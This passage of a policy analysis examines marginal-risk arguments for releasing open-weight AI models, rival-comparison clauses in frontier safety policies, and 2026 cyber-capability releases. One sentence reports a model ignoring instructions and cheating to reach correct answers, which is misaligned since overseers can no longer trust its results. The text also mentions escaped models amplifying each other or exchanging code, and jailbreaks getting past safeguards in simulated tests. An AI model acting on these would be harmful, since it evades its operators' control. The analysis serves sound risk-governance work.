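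GPT-4o would pass the relative test easily, because today's best open models are far more capable. But the people who miss it want its personality, which a more capable open model wouldn't replace. Many of them objected when OpenAI replaced it with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI could also respond to problems while it controlled the service. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering, and it later moved users to newer models. If the weights were public, other companies could offer GPT-4o indefinitely, in whichever version OpenAI had published. Public weights would also help researchers study why people became so attached to the model, but OpenAI could give researchers access without giving it to everyone.

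### Loss of control

Williams and colleagues think the premise is even less likely to hold for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In their example, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second could double the probability. Doubling is a close approximation. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one model causes an event is

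1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

The approximation gets worse as the number of models grows. Ten such models would give 9.6% rather than 10%, and a hundred would give 63% rather than 100%.

The two failures may well not be independent, since models trained on similar data with similar methods could fail in the same circumstances. If the correlation between the failures were 0.5, the chance of at least one would be about 1.5%. But the chance of both would rise from 0.01% to about 0.5%, and two failures may be worse than one. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

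People can also run many copies of each model, with different tools and owners. A release adds to the risk if people run the new model alongside the old ones or in places where they ran none before. The computers in SentinelLABS's scan held an average of three models in March and four by the end of the year, and nearly half advertised that their models could operate other software. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the computers, depending on the method, which makes it harder to find whoever is responsible for a copy that misbehaves. Most of these models were small and are unlikely to escape anyone's control, but copies of a larger model would be just as hard to trace.

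An older model may have much less than a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. If its chance were 0.1% and a stronger open model's were 1%, the chance that at least one of them causes such an event would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 1.1%. The older model adds only about 0.1 percentage points because its own chance is low, and it would add about the same if the stronger model did not exist. The relevant test is therefore what the older model can do by itself, not how it ranks against others.

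### When the premise holds

The relative argument is strong where a better open model is already well known, cheap to run and widely used. Withholding a weaker model then does little to stop misuse, and it denies researchers and small firms something useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the benefits of open weights as clear but the extra risk compared with closed models as uncertain. Withholding every older model because it might add some harm would give up those benefits for very little protection.

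Even if a release adds no harm, the developer may still bear some responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that precautions at that mine alone would have changed nothing, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. The analogy fits companies that are deciding at about the same time whether to publish similar models, because they could prevent the harm by all holding back. It fits less well once a stronger model is public, since no later developer can withdraw it. (The section "What happens when each release is judged against the last" covers a long series of releases.)

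When xAI openly released Grok 2 in August 2025, most of the capabilities that someone could misuse were probably already available elsewhere. DeepSeek's R1 was already famous, stronger open models were available in several sizes, and Grok 2's 500 GB of files and restrictive licence gave people little reason to prefer it. However, xAI published no test results that could rule out an unusual skill, and other Grok versions had produced hateful output, which was a reason to assess accidental harm separately.

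The premise that another release adds little harm is weaker for an older model that is better known than its open rivals, runs on cheaper machines, is easier to fine-tune or has a skill they lack. It is weakest for a model like GPT-4o, which could draw vulnerable people away from a service that its developer can still correct.

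## What happens when each release is judged against the last

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that assessors should judge openness by its marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of the models people can already download. But even a release that adds almost nothing becomes part of what people can download, so the next developer compares its model with a slightly higher baseline. The estimate of marginal risk can therefore be correct for every release while the total risk still increases by a large amount.

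### Small steps past a line

On an invented scale of hazardous capability, the best open model scores 20, and anything above 40 is too dangerous to publish. Developers follow the rule that a new open model may score at most 3 points more than the best existing one.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 15% |
| 2 | 23 | 26 | 13% |
| 3 | 26 | 29 | 12% |
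| 4 | 29 | 32 | 10% |
| 5 | 32 | 35 | 9% |
| 6 | 35 | 38 | 9% |
| 7 | 38 | 41 | 8% |

The seventh release crosses the threshold with a 3-point increase, the same size as the first release's. As a percentage of the baseline, the seventh increase is only about half as large as the first, so developers who reported percentages would seem to be getting more careful.

If the baseline starts at B, each step is s and the line is at H, the first release over the line is the smallest whole number n for which

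B + ns > H.

With steps of 1 point instead of 3, developers would need 21 releases to cross the threshold, so a smaller step only delays the crossing. A single company could also cross it by releasing its old models. If it had seven closed generations scoring 23, 26, 29 and so on up to 41, it could publish them oldest first, and every release would pass.

The rule also doesn't limit how fast this happens. One developer releasing one model a year would cross the line in the seventh year. Seven developers taking turns could cross it in one year, and each could truthfully say that it had added only 3 points. If all seven released on the same day, the best open model would score 23, because each developer would have compared its model with the same previous best score of 20.

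Williams and colleagues call the gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic. Each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small, and the total may grow unnoticed, especially if no regulator or other body monitors it. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep".

Measurement errors can speed up the rise in capability from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may have to rely on what its rivals publish about their models, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Suppose each developer overestimates the best open model by 2 points. The real step is then up to 5 points, and the fifth release can reach 45. Open rivals are easier to test than closed ones because anyone can download them, but companies can struggle to judge how capable even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

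The amount of testing can also change as the frontier advances. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends matching precautions to how a release compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for models that exceed it. A model scoring 41 would get that treatment if the closed frontier were at 40, but might get less a year later if the frontier had reached 80, even though it could do the same harm.

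### Staying below the best open model

A stricter rule permits only models that score below the best open one, so releases that follow it never raise the highest open score. If that score is 20, it is still 20 after any number of releases. A supporter of the relative argument can therefore accept the points above about small steps and adopt this rule instead. The rule suits older models, which often already score below the best open one.

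But the least cautious developer sets the limit for everyone who follows this rule. If one company ignores the rule and publishes a model scoring 45, the others may publish any model scoring below 45, including models above the line. Williams and colleagues describe this as a "race to the bottom", in which one company's defection leads others to lower their protections quickly for fear of losing business.

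Such a jump matters more because closed developers accumulate older models. Suppose five companies hold retired flagships scoring between 41 and 44. While the ceiling is 20, the rule forbids releasing any of them. Once someone publishes the model scoring 45, all five qualify for release on the same day. A well-informed misuser may gain little from them, but the public could then have six models above the line instead of one. Some of the five may be better known or cheaper to run than the first, and each can cause its own accidents. A hosting site that wanted to deter casual misusers would also have to remove all six.

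Errors in estimating the ceiling can slowly raise it, even under this rule. A developer that overestimates the ceiling by 2 points could publish a model scoring just under 22 when the true ceiling is 20. Eleven such mistakes in a row could take the ceiling past 40. Underestimates don't cancel these errors out, because a developer that underestimates the ceiling publishes a weaker model or nothing at all, which leaves the ceiling where it was.

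### How companies compare themselves with rivals

The large developers' policies contain looser comparisons than these numerical rules. The three policies below that companies updated or reconsidered in 2026 differ considerably in how they limit such comparisons.

OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions for adjusting safeguards in response to a rival's release. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says it may do so if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the month it came out.

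The condition about being more protective would be hard to meet with open weights. If the rival's model is also open, neither company has safeguards on its servers. OpenAI could be more protective only through measures built into the model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

The framework also allows a comparison with rivals that isn't subject to these conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's release could therefore make the group more lenient without OpenAI invoking the formal clause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but did not mention comparisons with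 rivals. The 2025 framework was still in force in September.

Google DeepMind's first policy, in 2024, included no such comparison. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the policy's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, then removed that line in September. It still holds that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind says that other public models can affect its judgement of the remaining misuse risk, for example because its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few protections.

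Google DeepMind does not list this comparison among its deployment considerations for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The omission fits the evidence on loss of control, where a second risky model can add its own chance of disaster. For both kinds of risk, however, Google DeepMind allows itself to treat the security of a model's weights as adequate if it matches that of similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April update also recommended stronger security for models past the misuse thresholds, including protection against insiders.

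Anthropic's policy has changed most. In 2023, the company would loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By October 2025, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

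Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Until then, it had committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, although a clause about rivals already allowed an exception. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

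The new policy also has more safeguards against unnoticed drift. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its share of that risk is small, it must publish a report explaining how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.

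For models that could largely automate AI research, Anthropic has made some commitments to raise its standards depending on its competitors. If every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work if necessary. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors lacks a strong case. Anthropic would also delay if it were clearly in the lead and could not yet make a strong case itself.

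Microsoft and Amazon published their policies in February 2025, and Williams and colleagues quote both. Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models, so an open release by any company can change Microsoft's assessment. Amazon's baseline also moves if the "existing tools" in its policy include other AI models, although the policy's only example is internet search.

Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing a company to compare its security with that of open models, but they find it unclear whether the code also allows such comparisons for safety measures.

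One company's release can also affect decisions at several other companies. If Meta published a model scoring 23 on the invented scale, Microsoft could include that model in its baseline, and Google DeepMind could cite it as a similar public model with few protections. Each company would be applying its own policy correctly.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's February 2025 policy uses an unusually demanding test, based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. A model counts as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

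The test gives a sensible answer if only one dangerous model exists. Suppose instead that three companies each have a model scoring 45, and that an attacker could carry out a particular attack with any one of them. Without the first company's model, the attacker would use the second or third, so the first model is not critical. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so all three pass, even though the attack could not happen if none of them were available.

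The first company to release its model would fail the test if the model were judged before the others existed, but it would pass too if it could count models that rivals were about to release. An older flagship passes as soon as anyone openly releases a model that could enable the same attack. Each additional dangerous model therefore makes the others less likely to count as critical.

The wording also leaves out models that make an attack much more likely without being essential to it. If an attack had a 20% chance of happening without a model and a 60% chance with it, the wording would not cover that model, because the attack could still happen without it.

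Estimates of marginal risk can similarly obscure the total. In the earlier example of three developers with independent 80% risks, the total risk was 99.2%, but each developer added only 3.2 percentage points to the risk already posed by the other two. Those three contributions sum to 9.6 points, so no developer's marginal estimate includes the remaining 89.6 points.

If each developer's risk were 1% instead, the total would be 2.97%. Each developer would add 0.98 points, so the three contributions would sum to 2.94 points and account for almost all of the risk. Each contribution would be about a third of the total. There are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so if they are similar and their risks are small and independent, each one's share is at least about a tenth of the total. A tenth of an unacceptable risk may well be unacceptable too. If ten developers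 contribute equally to a total risk of 5%, each one's share is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. It would take around 500 developers to bring each share down to 1 in 10,000.

So for similar models, a developer's contribution can be a tiny part of the total risk only if the risks overlap heavily, and in that case the contributions no longer add up to the total. But an old, weak model's share can be far below a tenth. If the model has very little ability to cause harm, it adds little risk however many other developers there are. A developer can show this by testing the model, without relying on what rivals have done.

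### Whether refusing alone helps

Anthropic says it changed its policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public. That could make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened.

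In the invented example, suppose the best open model scores 38 and a company has an older closed model that scores 41. If a rival is certain to publish a model that scores 41 next month, withholding the older model delays the crossing of the threshold by a month. If no rival is close, withholding it keeps the best open score at 38 for much longer. The company usually can't tell whether a rival is about to publish, and if it wants to publish, it has a motive to believe that one is. If its older model scores 37, the best open score stays at 38 whether or not the company publishes. The case for withholding the model then depends on other harms, such as accidents or misuse by people who would not have found the better model.

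Anthropic's reasons are also much weaker for old weights than for new models. A company that pauses training may lose its place at the frontier. Keeping a retired model closed means giving up the benefits of open release, but the company can still compete and do safety research, since it can go on training successors, selling access and studying the old model internally.

OpenAI gave up more in August 2026, when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, and did not make it conditional on rivals slowing down too. So even a company at the frontier can sometimes hold back alone, although two weeks is a short pause.

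Refusing may also protect the company in court. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company is more exposed to liability if it recognises a risk, protects against it, and later weakens the protection because a competitor has done so. Such a company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer that kept its flagship behind strict safeguards for a year and then published it would have this history. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and courts in different countries could disagree.

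### Rules that limit the drift

A developer that wants to keep comparing its models with others can limit the total increase in several ways. The table applies four rules to the same starting point of 20. The middle column assumes that everyone publishes the most capable models the rule allows.

| Rule | Best open model after seven releases | Highest score a follower may publish after an outsider publishes a 45 |
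|---|---|---|
| At most 3 above the best open model | 41 | 48 |
| Strictly below the best open model | 20 | Just under 45 |
| At most 10 above the starting level in total, in steps of up to 3 | 30 | 30 |
| At most 3 above a baseline frozen at 20 | 23 | 23 |

Disclosure isn't in the table because it doesn't set a limit. If all seven developers published their models' scores along with the increases, anyone could see that 38 was close to 40, but the seventh developer could still release its model. Anthropic's approval rule gives the board and the Trust a chance to refuse, at least inside one company.

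Disclosure also has to start early. Anthropic has to publish a full comparison only once it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. On the invented scale, it might not decide that until the ceiling was near 40, after six small steps. The company does promise more generally to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. Outsiders could track the total only if companies measured their models on a common scale, which they don't yet have.

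A cumulative risk budget directly limits the total increase across releases. Starting from a score of 20, a budget of 10 points would let developers release models scoring 23, 26 and 29, with 1 point left. On a single scale of capability, this is the same as an absolute threshold of 30. A budget that counts expected harm instead of the highest score is a different kind of rule, because a weaker model that attracted vulnerable users would use up some of the budget without raising the highest score.

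Developers would also have to share one budget, because five developers with separate budgets of 10 points each could take turns and raise the ceiling from 20 to 70. Someone would need to track the shared total and decide what to do when an outsider exceeded the budget. DeepSeek's new policy includes recording cumulative risk (see "Release rules that combine both tests").

A frozen baseline stops the drift after the first step. If the baseline is 20, a model scoring 23 passes, but one scoring 26 fails because it is 6 points above the baseline, even if the model scoring 23 is already public. OpenAI and Anthropic already use dated baselines for some weapons thresholds, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic.

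A frozen baseline can also block harmless releases. After an outsider publishes a model scoring 45, the rule still forbids releasing one that scores 30, even though it may add almost no risk and could be useful to researchers and small firms. The developer could instead update the baseline once a year. But if it simply adopted the best open model each time, the ceiling could again rise by up to 3 points a year and cross 40 in the seventh year. That is still slower than if seven developers took turns raising it within a single year, and each review would give developers a chance to check whether defences had improved.

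An outsider's model that scored 45 would also enter the baseline at the next review, and models scoring up to 48 would then be allowed. Reviewers could prevent this by excluding any model that scores above 40, but that cutoff would be an absolute threshold.

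## Delay as time to prepare defences

Under the rules discussed so far, waiting changes only the date of a release. The strongest argument for waiting is that defenders can use the time. If software companies spend those months repairing the flaws a model could exploit, a capability that was dangerous when new may be tolerable later.

A developer who justifies a delay as time to prepare defences has to show that defenders used that time, and the model's age or rank isn't evidence that they did. The events of 2026 are a good test, because a closed model with exceptional hacking skills appeared in April and an open model with similar but somewhat weaker skills followed in August.

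### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. It divides the route to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Keeping weights closed limits the spread, while adaptation works on the three later stages.

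Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid. Better intruder detection makes the attack harder to attempt, patching the grid's software makes it less likely to succeed, and backup generators keep hospitals running if it does. The generators would help even if nobody had found the software flaw in advance, so some preparation doesn't require an advanced model.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society time to prepare defences. They doubt that governments can restrict a fixed capability indefinitely, because training keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. A rule against a fixed capability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps individuals. A rule based on relative performance may stay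 practical for longer because it applies only to the leading developers, though Bernardi and colleagues think society would still need to adapt.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the same falling costs in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would mean watching more and more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear weapons were easier to control because they depend on enriched uranium, and even so, controlling them took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

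Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. If F is the date when people can clearly foresee a capability and P is the date when it becomes widely available, then

buffer = P − F.

Society can lengthen the buffer by keeping capable models closed for longer, which delays its end, or by forecasting capabilities better, which moves its start earlier. As an example of forecasting, Toner gives the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. If a frontier model reaches a capability in June and an open model reaches it in December, the buffer is six months, or ten if tests in February had already shown that the capability was coming.

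The time defenders have to prepare for a capability depends on when the first open model reaches it. A company that openly releases an older model that is still ahead of every open one shortens that time for everybody. If an equally capable open model is already out and well known, the preparation time has ended, and the company can't restore it by keeping its own model closed.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. AI may advance too quickly, power companies and hospitals may adapt too slowly, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The UK's AISI warns that the shrinking lag in cyber skills leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

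### What the delay has to cover

A delay protects a piece of software from attack only if defenders get access to a capable model before attackers do, and the software's owner produces a fix and users install it before the delay ends.

Suppose a fix becomes available d days into the delay, and from then on half of the remaining users install it every h days. If the developer publishes the weights after D days, the share of users still exposed is

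2^(−(D − d) ÷ h),

or everyone if D is no greater than d. The table uses invented values for h and assumes that the fix is ready after 30 days.

| Delay before the weights are public | Browsers (h = 7 days) | Office servers (h = 30 days) | Industrial equipment (h = 365 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100% exposed | 100% exposed | 100% exposed |
| 143 days | Under 0.01% | 7% | 81% |
| 365 days | Practically none | Under 0.1% | 53% |

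A two-week delay achieves nothing here because it ends before the fix exists. A delay of 143 days protects nearly everyone who updates promptly but few others. Slow patching is a problem for physical equipment. An industry commentator in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open hacking tools to do the most damage to equipment such as old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often don't know what they have and seldom patch it.

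The table covers one flaw that existed when the delay began. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and attackers can look for those too after the release. So a delay can reduce the backlog of old flaws, but software written later is protected only if defenders have also become permanently faster at finding flaws and shipping fixes.

### Project Glasswing's head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Instead, it gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The next version, Mythos 5, also went only to vetted organisations, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen.

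Mythos Preview's main advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had done this with Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber skills, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Defenders who had planned by that trend would have expected this level of skill in about November, so they had about seven months less to prepare.

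Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's later assessment of Z.ai's model. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations recorded publicly was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of its testing for weaknesses in under three weeks.

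Neither the 10,000 nor the recorded vulnerabilities count repairs. Mozilla can repair flaws quickly. Opus 4.6 found flaws in the JavaScript engine of one version of Firefox, and Mozilla had patched them all by the next version. Other software depends on a few maintainers. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a collection of programs whose maintainers can fix 400. After five months they have 3,000 known flaws left to fix, which would take another seven and a half months even if nobody found any more. A better tool for finding flaws lengthens that list. Mythos Preview did help with the repair work, though. It raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so people spent less time checking its reports.

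Epoch AI is less sure that defenders needed an exclusive model to find the flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, and the surge in discoveries may partly reflect the extra searching. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used other AI tools before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in their code and raised four false alarms. If earlier models could have found most of the 10,000 flaws, defenders could have started sooner with products already on sale, and the delay mattered less than the money and attention that came with it.

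Restricted access also left out many defenders. After a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on US frontier models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

By June, some people thought the head start was nearly over. That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these skills from malicious actors. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals have more to gain from a capable model they can run in private than from a stronger one they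 can't get.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

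Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber skills had developed faster than it expected, although Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which was released two months earlier, and completed more than three times as many tasks in the six-hour test of attack development.

Z.ai's protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy does not come with the screening or monitoring. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified such a copy.

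Even the refusals were weak. Fasano and colleagues reported on 29 September that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that it could help defenders as well. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others agree that the model is unusually capable:

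- The US government's CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model, as Fasano and colleagues note.
- The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
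- Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular's separate tests also showed GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignoring instructions and cheating to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That is a reason to check how a model got its score before relying on it.

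These assessments all appeared after the weights were public, CAISI's after 20 days, Anthropic's after 32 days, and Irregular's and the Japanese institute's after about two months. Z.ai's partners may have learned a lot during the two weeks, but most defenders learned how capable the model was only after attackers could download it.

Judging the release by the two weeks alone would be unfair, because some defenders had longer to prepare. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's participants had already had that stronger model for almost five months. A small software company outside both Glasswing and Z.ai's early programme had no comparable head start.

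### Fixes that had not reached users

In October, Epoch AI tested one way that attackers could use an open model even against a company that repairs its software quickly. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's public code before the finished update reaches users. During this interval, which security researchers call the *patch gap*, a published fix can reveal the flaw to an attacker. Epoch AI set GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in an offline environment, using only information that was public when each version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

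The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a malicious webpage would have been enough to let an attacker steal files from the user's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai itself, refused or blocked the work, although Epoch AI had presented it as a security exercise.

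The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic environment, so a newcomer might have to spend much more than $1,000 to succeed for the first time. Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. One candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish in early November.

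Six successes out of six are also less conclusive than they look. Even if the attempts had been independent, a true success rate as low as 61% would produce six in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). They weren't, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which Mozilla didn't know about. Epoch AI reported the flaw and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

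Anthropic had found the same weakness with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also did so from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These rates per fix understate the exposure, because an update often contains several fixes and an attacker needs only one. With five fixes, each offering an independent 44% chance, at least one would work about 95% of the time:

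1 − (10 ÷ 18)⁵ ≈ 0.95.

Z.ai could not have prevented this by waiting longer. Mozilla will keep publishing fixes, and each one opens a new gap whether the weights came out in August or the following spring. A longer delay would have helped only if software makers had used it to shorten the gap. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to get updates to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, but an attack that takes two days to build still leaves users exposed for most of that week.

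### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected that security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing problems rather than a new level of risk. As evidence he cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same capability threshold. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

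Others had predicted much worse in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the spread of such skills could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers with Mythos to find previously unknown flaws in nearly all software and cause chaos.

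A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities followed, including in the software-development platform GitLab. People online named the wave "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and no longer felt sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects that the software industry will have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He also gives more credit to people who had described a period of instability without predicting collapse. He points out that finding an exploit, as in the Firefox experiment, is only one step, since an attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

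GLM-5.3's release is a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. GLM-5.3 was somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview and, more importantly, came out after Glasswing's participants had spent almost five months looking for flaws. An open Mythos in April would have reached attackers while all 10,000 of those flaws were still unknown to the software's owners. September could have been quiet because the danger was exaggerated, as Lambert argues, or because the delay worked. Software that Glasswing never covered would be a better test. If attackers mostly left that alone too, Lambert's explanation would be more likely.

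The October disclosures don't settle the argument either. People usually disclose a flaw so that its owner can fix it, so a rise in disclosures can reflect harder work by defenders. Recorded vulnerabilities had already surged in April and May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the earlier of the two GLM models, so neither model can have started the increase, though they may have added to it later. Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but this was also defensive work.

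Actual attacks would be better evidence, but they are difficult to trace to a particular model. In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert considers this a poor indicator because hackers have robbed that industry for years. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model take actions, and an open-source agent can run a closed model, so the attack may not have used an open model. It also happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

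The public record probably undercounts attacks with open models. A company that runs a closed model can see misuse on its own servers and report it, as Anthropic did with an espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. Nobody has comparable logs for a model running on an attacker's machine. So the lack of confirmed disasters from GLM-5.3 is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not much about smaller thefts and break-ins. Epoch AI's experiment shows that an open model can carry out a serious attack cheaply, but not that any criminal has done so.

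Lambert also argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders, and Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports him. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, according to The Next Web. Open models help both attackers and defenders, and which side benefits more probably depends on who patches quickly. A large cloud company that scans its code with GLM-5.3 can repair what it finds within days, while the owner of an old door-control system faces the risk and gets little of the benefit.

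On this evidence, the predictions of disaster look too strong for a release that followed months of defensive work, but Lambert hasn't shown that the work was unnecessary. The restricted period in 2026 seems to have been useful, mainly to large software makers that had access and the staff to make repairs. There is little sign that Z.ai's additional two weeks changed much for anyone outside its partner programme.

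### Biology and other slow defences

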